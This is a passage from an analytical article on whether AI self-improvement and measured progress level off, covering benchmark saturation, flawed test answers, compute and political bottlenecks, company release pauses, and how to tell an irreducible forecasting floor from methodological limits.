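The result is sensitive to uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold would raise $g_A/g_R$ to 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and including such growth would raise the threshold again.

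A self-improvement loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration may still have no ceiling, because diminishing returns can keep slowing growth without stopping it.

### How a test creates a false ceiling

A test score cannot rise above 100%. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later, so its scores can measure almost none of their later progress.

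Test scores follow an S-shaped curve as they approach 100%, even if ability grows steadily. Suppose a system's odds of solving a typical problem start at 1 to 100 and become ten times better every year. Its score rises from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The gain shrinks from 41 percentage points in the third year to 8 in the fourth, although the odds improve tenfold in both. Indices that combine easy and hard tests can reduce this effect, but only while some tests remain difficult.

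Faulty questions can make scores level off well below 100%. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, even a more intelligent model gets no credit for solving it correctly. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of its 43 hardest problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

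OpenAI found similar flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models repair faults in real software. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the test. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole test, so a perfect programmer would score only 84% if the checks rejected every correct solution to them. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model might pass a flawed check by remembering the expected solution.

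### Shortages, pauses and uneven progress

Progress can also flatten because AI improves only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one step needs by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by just under half, and further improvements to that step save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Progress would resume if AI learned to improve the other step too.

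Some components do have low ceilings. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. But the limit on this program is weak evidence about how much other algorithms could improve, and some have already become more efficient by orders of magnitude.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. If budgets stopped growing, progress would slow even if much better systems were possible. Politics may also limit computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also suggest that filtering out bad training text may bring only a one-time gain.

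Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. In September, according to Reuters, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. A chart of public models would flatten if companies didn't release their best systems, even if those systems were improving faster than before. Chen and colleagues observe that outsiders can see self-improvement inside the leading companies only through what those companies publish.

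Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one input at a time. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the computing power restored growth, the cause would be a shortage of chips, not the unpredictability of the world.

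### How to recognise an entropy floor

If entropy were the cause, independently built and well-calibrated systems would converge on the same probabilities for the same questions, and so make the same errors. More computing power, more data and better sensors would not reduce those errors.

Calibration matters because faulty questions can also make every system fail in the same places. Suppose all the leading systems stay at 90% on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. If the official answers to ten questions are wrong, a strong system may give the correct answer to all 100 with 99% confidence. Its log loss is 6.6 bits on each faulty question and averages 0.68 bits over the whole test, because it is far too confident for a system that scores 90%. If instead the outcomes are random, and the likelier answer to each question has a 10% chance of being wrong, a well-calibrated system gives its answers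 only 90% confidence. Its average loss is then 0.47 bits, which equals the entropy of each outcome.

Equal average scores are not enough to show that a ceiling is near either. Metaculus's bots and professional forecasters nearly tied in summer 2026, but two teams can have the same average while making their errors on different questions. Combining their forecasts might then beat both, which would show that neither had reached the limit. The systems also need to be independent. If they learned from the same text or copied the same market price, they could make the same errors, and those errors could look like randomness.

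More computing power may fail to improve forecasts only because nobody has found the right method. On the cellular automaton rule 30, for example, different neural networks could all give the same well-calibrated 50% forecasts, even though the rule is deterministic and none of the uncertainty is entropy. If larger versions of one kind of system all reach the same error floor, researchers should test whether very different methods can get below it.

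The hardest condition to test is whether better observations would improve predictions, because one can always imagine another sensor. All the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge predicted poorly, but they had only the survey, so their results show at most a floor on the error of predictions made from that survey.

Small remaining errors are also hard to detect. Suppose that each event in a contest has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time and another says 65%. The second has an excess loss of only 0.008 bits per question, and luck affects their scores so much that it takes about 1,400 questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. If the second forecaster said 69%, it would take about 34,000. In most contests, a system close to the floor would appear to have reached it.

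Repeated failures to improve predictions can't prove that a limit exists, because a later system that reliably did better with the same observations would refute it. The evidence for a limit is stronger when a theory explains why the attempts fail, as quantum mechanics does for radioactive decay. No comparable theory exists for elections or wars.
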